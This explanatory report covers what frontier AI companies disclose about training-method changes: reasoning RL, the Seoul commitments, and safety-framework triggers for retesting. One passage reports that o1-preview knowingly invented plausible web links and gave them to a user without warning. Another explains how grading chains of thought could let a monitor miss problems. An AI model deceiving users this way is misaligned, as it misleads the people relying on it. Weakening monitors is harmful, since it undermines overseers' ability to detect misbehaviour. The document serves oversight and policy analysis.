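# What AI Companies Promise and Publish About Changes in Training Methods

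## Training methods, safety frameworks and system cards

The best-known frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it will test its models for severe risks (such as help with building biological weapons) and how it will act on the results. With most major models, each also publishes a system card, which Google calls a model card, reporting the company's tests of that model, the safeguards around it and, briefly, its training. A training method is the procedure that turns data and computing power into a model: the stages, the algorithm and what earns a reward. Companies sometimes change their methods. Outsiders can rarely observe these changes directly and mostly learn of them from what the company publishes, whether by choice, under an earlier promise or because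 a law requires it.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the company trains a neural network to predict a very large body of text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Engineers track progress by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and he stresses that it does not depend on anything the company does to the model after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

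For years companies made progress mainly by doing more pretraining. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's pretraining grew by a factor of 1,000,000 between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples worth imitating. In the standard set-up, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) lays it out, each example holds a question $x$, an expert's written reasoning and the expert's answer. If $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the tokens of that reasoning and answer, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

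$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. The arithmetic is that of pretraining. Only the text is different.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model, rather than an expert, produces the attempt $o$, which consists of some reasoning $z$ and an answer $y$. A grader, which is a program or another model, gives the attempt a score $R(x,o)$, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes training against a learned judge, which teaches the model what people prefer, from training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. If the program checks only the final answer, training reinforces any reasoning that leads to a correct one, whatever form it takes. The company could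 also let the grader read the reasoning, in which case the score can depend on it.

### What changed with o1-preview

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the model that popularized the term "reasoning model". A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this text is called its chain of thought (CoT). Companies had already been using RL to make chatbots helpful and polite, but large-scale RL aimed at the chain of thought itself was new. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time spent reasoning on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1-preview solved 45% and the full o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem.

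OpenAI's o1 outperformed GPT-4o without a proportionally larger training run. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across the GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the result was about 9, although o1 most likely took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and the comparison is complicated by the extra compute that reasoning models use when answering. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning, Epoch AI attributes roughly half the gain to training and half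 to the longer reasoning.

Better evidence came out two years later, in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Kaplan compared those figures with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to the technology reporter Hamza Faisal (Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a bigger pretraining effort, has a lower loss of about 0.876 but scores only 137. Since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, most of the difference in their scores must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, including letting the models do extra reasoning.

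The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He reads the same curve as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, with pretraining gains resuming from GPT-5.3 onward. That may be a little overstated. He reports but doubts the concern that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact, though OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to measure on. The timing of the wider speed-up is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of capability gains to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

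The o1 series is a clear case of a training-method change, meaning a new stage, algorithm, reward source or architecture. The millionfold growth from GPT-1 to GPT-4 was mostly scaling, meaning more data and computing power for the same procedure. The step from o1 to o3 also looks like scaling, because Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also changed the procedure.

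### Why outsiders need to know the method

Researchers, evaluators and regulators outside a company check its models with tests and monitors that rely on assumptions about how the models were made. For example, a test may limit the length of an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text with extended reasoning as without it, and Epoch AI found that higher length limits tend to bring larger gains. An evaluator who kept the limit that suited an older model would probably underestimate the new one, which is a worse error than overestimating it when testing for dangerous abilities.

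Test results for an older model don't carry over to a new one either. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the score rose from 0.22 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.84 for o1-preview. But OpenAI (2024) reported in the o1 system card that accuracy on bias-test questions whose correct answer is "unknown" fell from 0.97 to 0.63, because o1-preview was much less likely to choose that option. The models differ in other ways too, so RL may not explain all of this. Still, someone relying on GPT-4o's results would have underestimated o1-preview's resistance to such prompts and overestimated its accuracy on those bias questions.

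The same problem affects rules. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan objects that such a limit could also push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier and possibly less safe training afterwards. A limit of this kind works only if its enforcers know which stage of training produces the new ability.

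Of the safeguards, monitors depend most closely on the training method. A readable chain of thought lets a safety team inspect a model's intermediate processing, which, OpenAI noted in the o1 system card, was previously available only as large blocks of illegible numbers. OpenAI had GPT-4o check about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought for deception, and it flagged 0.8% of the responses. In one of them, a user who had received a brownie recipe with a few references asked for more. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should write plausible ones, and its answer then listed invented links with no warning. Someone who saw only the answer would have had to try the links to find out that they were invented.

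Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can detect what the model intends or is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and examines how monitorability varies with the amount of RL and pretraining. Monitorability may not last, and in 2024 OpenAI was already "wary" that chains of thought might not be fully legible or faithful to the process behind the answer. At the launch of o1, it also argued that monitoring works only if the company does not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. If a company later let a grader score the reasoning, the reasoning would become less informative, but the monitor might still report no problems.

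Outsiders could not easily catch this by reading the chains of thought, because OpenAI shows users a model-written summary instead of the raw text. They therefore have to rely on the company's own account of what it rewarded. OpenAI's reasons for withholding the raw text included user experience, the option of monitoring, and competitive advantage.

### Three depths of disclosure

A company can describe a change in its training method at three levels of detail. The least detailed is to say only that the method has changed. OpenAI disclosed this much about o1 on the day of release, and it is enough for an evaluator to know to rerun the old tests and question their settings.

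At the middle level of disclosure, a company reports the properties of its training method that bear on safety, such as whether a grader saw the chain of thought, whether the reward came from a program, human preferences or another model, and how large the RL stage was relative to pretraining. Most of these can be stated in a sentence or two, and the designer of a monitor needs them. For o1, OpenAI explained why the chain of thought had to stay free of policy training, but it did not identify the grader or give the size of the RL stage.

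The deepest level of disclosure is the full recipe, which describes the data, algorithm, reward design and settings in enough detail for another team to reproduce the result. OpenAI did not publish one for o1. *o1 a technical primer*, which tries to reconstruct the method from the announcement and other hints, says "we don't know exactly how o1 works". Epoch AI found that most frontier developers had disclosed relatively little about how they train reasoning models. The main exception was the Chinese company DeepSeek, with its R1 model.

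Outsiders can't make up for silence at the middle depth by studying the finished model. Epoch AI tried to estimate the size of o1's RL stage by looking at comparable models whose makers had released more. For DeepSeek-R1 the RL stage came to about 20% of the cost of pretraining. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra it was under 1%, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning under 0.01%. All three scored well on benchmarks, so a good score reveals very little about how much RL went into a model. (The last two had first trained on reasoning examples from other companies' models, which complicates the comparison.)

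The distinction between the middle depth and the recipe is slightly blurred. A loss curve contains no instructions for building a model, but Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's took some consideration because it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. He judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan, who replied with Anthropic's curve, remarked that companies rarely share this kind of data.

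### Four channels, and which of them are promises

Companies make these disclosures through four main channels, and only one, the safety framework, is a promise. In a framework, a company commits in advance, typically by naming capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or hold back a model. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the independent evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy and finds nine recurring elements, including thresholds, security for the model's weights, the timing of tests and conditions for halting development. None of the nine is a description of how the company trains its models. Frameworks mainly cover what a model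 can do, and a new training method matters chiefly when it calls for a test or changes the result of one. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A system card is a record of one model at one time, and it doesn't commit the company to anything about the next model. The o1 system card has a short section on data and training, followed by many pages of test results. A company can, however, promise in its safety framework to publish system cards, and a missing or empty card may then break that promise.

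Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risks of its models, every three to six months. This is also a record, but it contains a good deal of judgment, and the public sees only part of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public material such as internal test suites. METR saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Outside reviewers like METR are therefore better informed than the public but restricted in what they can pass on. When METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still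 disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them.

The last channel is the confidential filing, a report that a company makes to a government and that the public does not see. In principle it could give more detail than any public document, since competitors will not read it, but outsiders may not even know what it has to contain. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed with the White House on a voluntary arrangement for the government to review frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the terms were not public for the time being, so a reader of the news could not find out whether the review covers training methods.

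Some of the most useful facts have appeared outside the four. OpenAI explained in a product announcement why it left o1's chain of thought alone, and Pachocki released the loss curve in an essay. Unless a company also writes such a practice into its framework, it has made no promise there to continue the practice with the next model.

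## What companies promised at Seoul in 2024

On May 21, 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1-preview, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology department said the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

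*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a preamble and eight paragraphs, numbered I to VIII. The word "training" occurs once in AGORA's archived copy. No paragraph requires a company to describe its training method or announce a change in it. Several paragraphs can still apply to a new method, because it can change a model's abilities or weaken a safeguard.

### What the companies agreed to assess and disclose

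Under paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life cycle. They must do so before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The text gives no criterion for what is appropriate, so a company that switches to a new reward source halfway through development could run an extra assessment or wait until the model is finished. Assessments should also consider how well the model's safeguards work and the context in which the company develops it. The training method is arguably part of that context, but "should" is weaker than the "will" used for the assessment itself.

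Paragraph II requires companies to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close their models are to those thresholds. A new training method matters here only through its effects. If RL makes a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, the company has to notice that the model is closer to a threshold, but it doesn't have to attribute the improvement to RL.

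Paragraph III comes closest to addressing training methods. Companies must explain how they will identify and implement safeguards, such as "modifying system behaviours", which they do largely through training. A company that relies on RL to make its model refuse dangerous requests would have to explain this at least in general terms. Under the remaining duties, companies must not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds (IV), must keep checking that the safeguards are adequate (V), and must assign people and resources to the work (VI).

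Paragraph VII requires "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The commercial exception is narrower than a general right to keep trade secrets, because the commercial harm has to outweigh the benefit to society. But the company makes that judgment itself, no outside body reviews it, and the company doesn't have to list what it withheld.

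Companies "should still" share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The British government, which co-sponsored the commitments, would get this information from either company only if that company chose to treat it as another trusted actor.

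Paragraph VIII requires each company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. The exceptions in paragraph VII don't apply here, so a company can't cite commercial secrecy to avoid answering. But the answer can be short. Anthropic, for example, names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organizations that have tested its models. The list doesn't show whether any of them learned how Anthropic trained the models.

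### Public updates when "approaches" change

In the preamble, the signatories note that their "approaches" may evolve, and they promise to be transparent about this, "including their reasons, through public updates". The sentence refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to managing risk, being accountable and being transparent, such as ways of setting thresholds or choosing safeguards. A company could move from supervised fine-tuning to large-scale RL and go on managing risks as before, in which case this promise would not require it to announce the change.

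A change in training can also lead to a change in a company's approach to safety. Suppose a company's framework lists chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard, and the company later starts CoT grading, which means letting the grader see the chain of thought during RL. This may make the monitor less reliable. If the company then relies on a different safeguard, its approach to safety has changed and it owes the public an update with reasons. If its framework had never listed monitoring as a safeguard, the same change in training would not require an update. How much a company has to disclose therefore depends partly on how much it chose to put in its framework.

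### A new training method under the commitments

A signatory that adopted CoT grading for its next model could meet the Seoul commitments on risk assessment and disclosure without mentioning the grader. Before releasing the model, it must assess the risks and compare them with its thresholds. It must also tell the public how it did this, unless an exception in paragraph VII applies, and explain whether outsiders took part. The company would satisfy this wording if it reported that it had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, found it below the threshold and had a government institute repeat the tests.

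The commitments oblige a company to disclose a safety-relevant property of its training, such as what information the grader receives, only if that property is part of a safeguard or the risk assessment, and subject to the exceptions. The company may withhold the full recipe in practically every case, because most of it has nothing to do with paragraphs I to VI and the commercial exception would probably cover the rest. Governments have no stronger claim to the recipe, since the fuller sharing under paragraph VII concerns the same six paragraphs.

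Transparency about the risk assessment could be read more broadly to include such properties, since outsiders need them to judge the tests. This reading fits the purpose of paragraph VII. The commercial exception would be a weak reason to withhold such information, because a sentence on whether the grader read the chain of thought would give competitors little useful information. But a company could reject this reading without contradicting the text. OpenAI went beyond what it had clearly promised at Seoul when it announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale RL.

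### Who signed and who published a framework

The list of signatories has grown to 20 with the addition of 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates the latest additions to February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline for frameworks.

METR's December 2025 survey lists twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, as having none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It omits IBM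 and Samsung.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent figures, but only for the seven signatories among the nine leading developers it grades. Five of the seven had published a framework by June 3, 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes open models like its own, which outsiders can scrutinize independently. That is a fair point about testing, but the commitments don't exempt open models, and a model's weights don't reveal what its grader rewarded.

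The other two developers in the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed the Seoul commitments. But DeepSeek was unusually open about R1, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to how open it is about training.

The deadline probably had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, although legislation in California and the European Union was also pushing them to do so. But shortly after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

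### The record on transparency and outside involvement

There is less evidence on paragraphs VII and VIII in particular. The Future of Life Institute's indicator for Seoul records which companies signed, which published a framework and how far they have implemented it. Anthropic's rating of "substantially implemented" rests on the company's own survey answer. Stelling and colleagues offer more detail, scoring the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the criteria correspond closely to the Seoul text, although none was taken from it.

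| What the framework promises | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about test results (VII) | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Sharing information with industry and governments (VII) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| External audit or review (VIII) | 75% | 50% | 10% |

OpenAI scored 10% on sharing because its framework mentions working with governments and industry bodies but doesn't specify what it would share. Anthropic scored 75% on external review for a roughly annual check on whether it follows its own procedures, which doesn't establish whether the procedures work. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company can therefore name its testers, as paragraph VIII requires, and still edit or block what they publish.

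These scores are for written promises, and practice can be worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Fortune (2025) asked whether British or American government institutes had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the kind of question paragraph VIII covers, but Google's statement did not address it. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing that model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments.

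Companies have also been uneven in keeping the preamble's promise to explain changes of approach. In August 2025 xAI published a new version of its framework that turned several firm commitments into things it "may" do and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. By contrast, Anthropic published its reasons at length in February 2026 when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. That satisfies the preamble, but the preamble offers little protection, because a company can comply with it while weakening a promise as important as the one in paragraph IV. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pause pledges.

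Outside trackers can grade only what companies make public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of pledges from 2023, and the average was 53%. It mainly recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. In paragraph VII of the Seoul text, companies promise to disclose this, with exceptions, but nothing in the text commits them to making the disclosures verifiable.

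### What Paris and Delhi added

Later summits added nothing on training methods. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but according to *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026), that summit's agenda was about public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the emphasis had moved to adoption and economic development.

Companies made two new voluntary pledges in New Delhi. One, called "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*, is to produce evidence for policymakers on how people use AI. The other concerns testing models in more languages and local contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. A company could fulfill both by publishing usage statistics and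 test scores, without disclosing anything about how it trained its models.

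## Which training changes trigger new safety tests

At Seoul, companies agreed to assess their models before deployment, but each could largely decide for itself what else calls for an assessment. Their safety frameworks are more specific. Each has a trigger clause that sets out which changes require the company to retest a model for dangerous abilities. The early clauses relied on a measure called effective compute, and usually also required tests at set intervals. In 2025, OpenAI replaced those numbers with its own judgment of how capable a model has become, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done the same by 2026.

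### Effective compute

Testing again only when a training run uses much more computing power, such as four times as much as the last one, would be the simplest rule, but it could miss improvements from better training methods. These can improve a model with hardly any extra compute. In an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said it preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" to Anthropic's term, "Responsible Scaling Policy", because capability can rise dramatically "without significant increase in scale", for example through better algorithms. Eleven months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which fits that description well.

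Effective compute is meant to correct for this. It is the amount of compute that the old method would have needed to produce a model as good as the new one. Let $f(C)$ be the score that the old method reaches with training compute $C$. If a model scores $P$, its effective compute is

$$C_{\text{eff}} = f^{-1}(P),$$

and the growth from one model to the next is

$$K = \frac{C_{\text{eff}}^{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{eff}}^{\text{old}}}.$$

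When the clauses speak of a 2x or 4x increase in effective compute, they mean $K = 2$ or $K = 4$.

If the company knows how much more efficient its method has become, it can multiply that by the growth in raw compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute grows 3x and efficiency improves 3x, for a total of 9x. Twice that rate of progress would mean about 81x in the same period, because there would be two 9x steps instead of one.

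### The first triggers

Version 1 of the policy, which Anthropic (2023) adopted in September 2023, required tests after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the dangerous level. It aimed for a 6x buffer, so that a model could grow by 4x between tests without passing that level unnoticed.

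Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, had a similar clause with a wider interval. The company was "aiming" to test after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

The beta version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December 2023, had the lowest numerical threshold and the broadest wording. OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever there was a "2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" (strictly, an increase of more than 2x). The clause doesn't define a major breakthrough. The breakthrough condition would oblige OpenAI to test a model because its method was new, even if OpenAI hadn't worked out whether the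 method more than doubled effective compute. That is useful when the gain is hard to measure.

Anthropic revised its clause in October 2024, a month after the release of o1-preview. Under the revised clause, as worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last comprehensively tested model. This meant either a 4x increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing more capability out of a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy, could also order a comprehensive test at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

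The revision extended the calendar interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The longer interval is a reasonable trade-off if models improve steadily between tests. It looks worse if a new RL method can produce a large gain within a few weeks, which was becoming more likely at the time.

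### A worked example

Suppose a company has a model that took 100 units of compute to train. With the old method, its score on a set of risk-relevant tests rises by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The company then adds an RL stage that costs 5 units, and the score goes up by 14 points. Raw compute has grown by a factor of 1.05. Effective compute has grown by

$$K = 10^{14/20} \approx 5.$$

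The old method would have needed about 500 units to reach the new score. The new method accounts for a factor of almost 4.8 (5 divided by 1.05), and the 5% increase in compute accounts for the rest.

Suppose also that the company last ran its full tests two months ago. The early clauses then give different results:

| Clause | Threshold | Does $K = 5$ trigger a test? | When does the calendar require one? |
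|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta version (2023) | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Yes | No fixed interval |
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | 4x, or three months | Yes by test scores, no by loss | In one month |
| Anthropic, version 2 (from October 2024) | 4x, or six months of fine-tuning | Unclear | In four months |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 (2024) | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning | No | In one month |

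A trigger based on raw compute would not have required new safety tests at any of these thresholds. Effective compute is a better basis for a trigger, but only if the company applies it to the finished model.

The entry for Anthropic's second version is "unclear" because the text supports two readings. The 4x condition could cover the model in the example because it refers to automated tests, on which that model does much better. But in a footnote, Anthropic describes effective compute in terms of a pretrained model and says it plans to track this measure during pretraining. The policy also has a condition for fine-tuning, measured in calendar time because Anthropic did "not yet have a metric" for gains from fine-tuning. This suggests that the 4x condition was not meant to cover those gains. On that reading, the company in the example could release its new model and wait up to four months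 before testing it comprehensively, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened.

The example is conservative compared with o1, which Epoch AI estimated at about 9x on one science benchmark. If that figure held for risk-relevant tests, o1 would have exceeded even Google DeepMind's 6x threshold.

### Why the gain is hard to measure

Whether a compute trigger fires depends most on how effective compute is measured. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined effective compute to include better fine-tuning techniques, but suggested tracking it through measures such as loss on a test set. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, so by that measure $K$ would be close to 1 for the whole series and no compute trigger would fire.

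Test scores do reflect the gain, but a small error in the score becomes a large error in $K$. If the true improvement in the worked example is between 11 and 17 points, $K$ could be anywhere from $10^{11/20} \approx 3.5$ to $10^{17/20} \approx 7.1$. The lower figure is below Anthropic's 4x trigger and the upper is above Google DeepMind's 6x trigger. The company also has to know the curve $f$ at 500 units of compute. If it has never trained a model that large with the old method, it has to extrapolate from smaller models.

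RL also tends to improve some abilities much more than others. Suppose a new method is worth 8x on coding tests and 1.5x on biology tests. Their ordinary average is 4.75x, above a 4x trigger, but their geometric mean, the usual choice for averaging multiples, is about 3.5x, below the trigger. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and it called the right method an open research question. The choice of weights could determine whether a comprehensive test takes place.

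The result also depends on how the company runs the tests. For example, a tight limit on the length of answers can hide part of a reasoning model's gain. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in writing before it answers) and best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

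According to the log, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer in its policy, because its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk at the time, when capabilities improved more smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A change in training method is one of the more likely reasons that capabilities would stop improving smoothly with scale.

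### From numbers to judgment

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops both the 2x trigger and the one for algorithmic breakthroughs, though its change log doesn't include this among its twelve key changes. The framework now applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks aren't addressed by an existing Safeguards Report, an internal document on how OpenAI will keep a particular risk low. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

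OpenAI clearly had reasoning models in mind when it wrote this version. It notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which lets it release better models more often. In response, it chose to rely more on fast automated tests, checked by occasional slower and deeper investigations. So a change in training affected how OpenAI tests its models, even though the framework no longer names such a change as a reason to test.

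Under OpenAI's second version, the company in the worked example would have to test the model if it was released as a new frontier model. If the company presented the model as an update, it would have to test it only if the update could plausibly reach a threshold. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. A 14-point gain should be reason enough, but only if someone notices it.

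Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, distinguishes between a new model and a new version of an existing one. Google treats two versions as one model if most of their underlying abilities come from a single "foundational training run". The framework doesn't define that term, but the most natural reading is pretraining. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with an exception for some small, low-risk releases. A new version gets a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risks.

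Google carries out "material capability change assessments" on various checkpoints after a post-training run. These draw on the model's provenance, size, modality (whether it handles text, images and so on) and performance on general benchmarks. Google may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. Checking after post-training makes sense because that is when the effect of a new RL stage would show. "Provenance" could include how Google trained the model, although the framework doesn't say so.

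Under these rules, the model in the worked example would probably count as a new version, since almost all of its compute went into the original training run. Its higher score would meet the condition on performance. But if the previous version had been far below every threshold, Google could still conclude that its reasons for accepting the risks were still valid, and skip the full assessment. A review by a team member at the research organization GovAI, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the new structure makes it clearer when Google reassesses a model, but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

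In the third version of Anthropic's policy, the trigger now leads to a published risk analysis. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must publish this analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy attaches no number to this phrase. It now mentions effective compute only in a footnote, which helps define how fast AI progress must become before Anthropic considers its own research dramatically accelerated. A related promise was somewhat more concrete because it gave outsiders a named model to compare against. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that clearly exceeds Opus 4.5's capabilities.

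Version 3.4 has a second trigger, for models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analyzed. This trigger depends on risk, not only on capability. The regular Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all publicly deployed models whether or not a trigger has been met, and they include tests of the models' alignment.

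### The case for capability triggers

A trigger based on capability catches a dangerous improvement whether it comes from a larger training run, better data, a new RL algorithm or something nobody planned. OpenAI stated this aim for its framework in 2023. A trigger based on method would need a list of changes, and the next important change might not be on it. For example, a rule written in early 2024 might well have listed new architectures and larger datasets but missed large-scale RL on the chain of thought.

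Companies also adjust their training constantly, and most adjustments make little difference to dangerous abilities. If every new reward source required months of testing, the tests would probably become superficial. Anthropic reported something similar about its three-month interval. If only "major" changes required new tests, there would be arguments about which changes are major. For example, it would be hard to decide whether the step from o1 to o3 was major, since it may have been only scaling.

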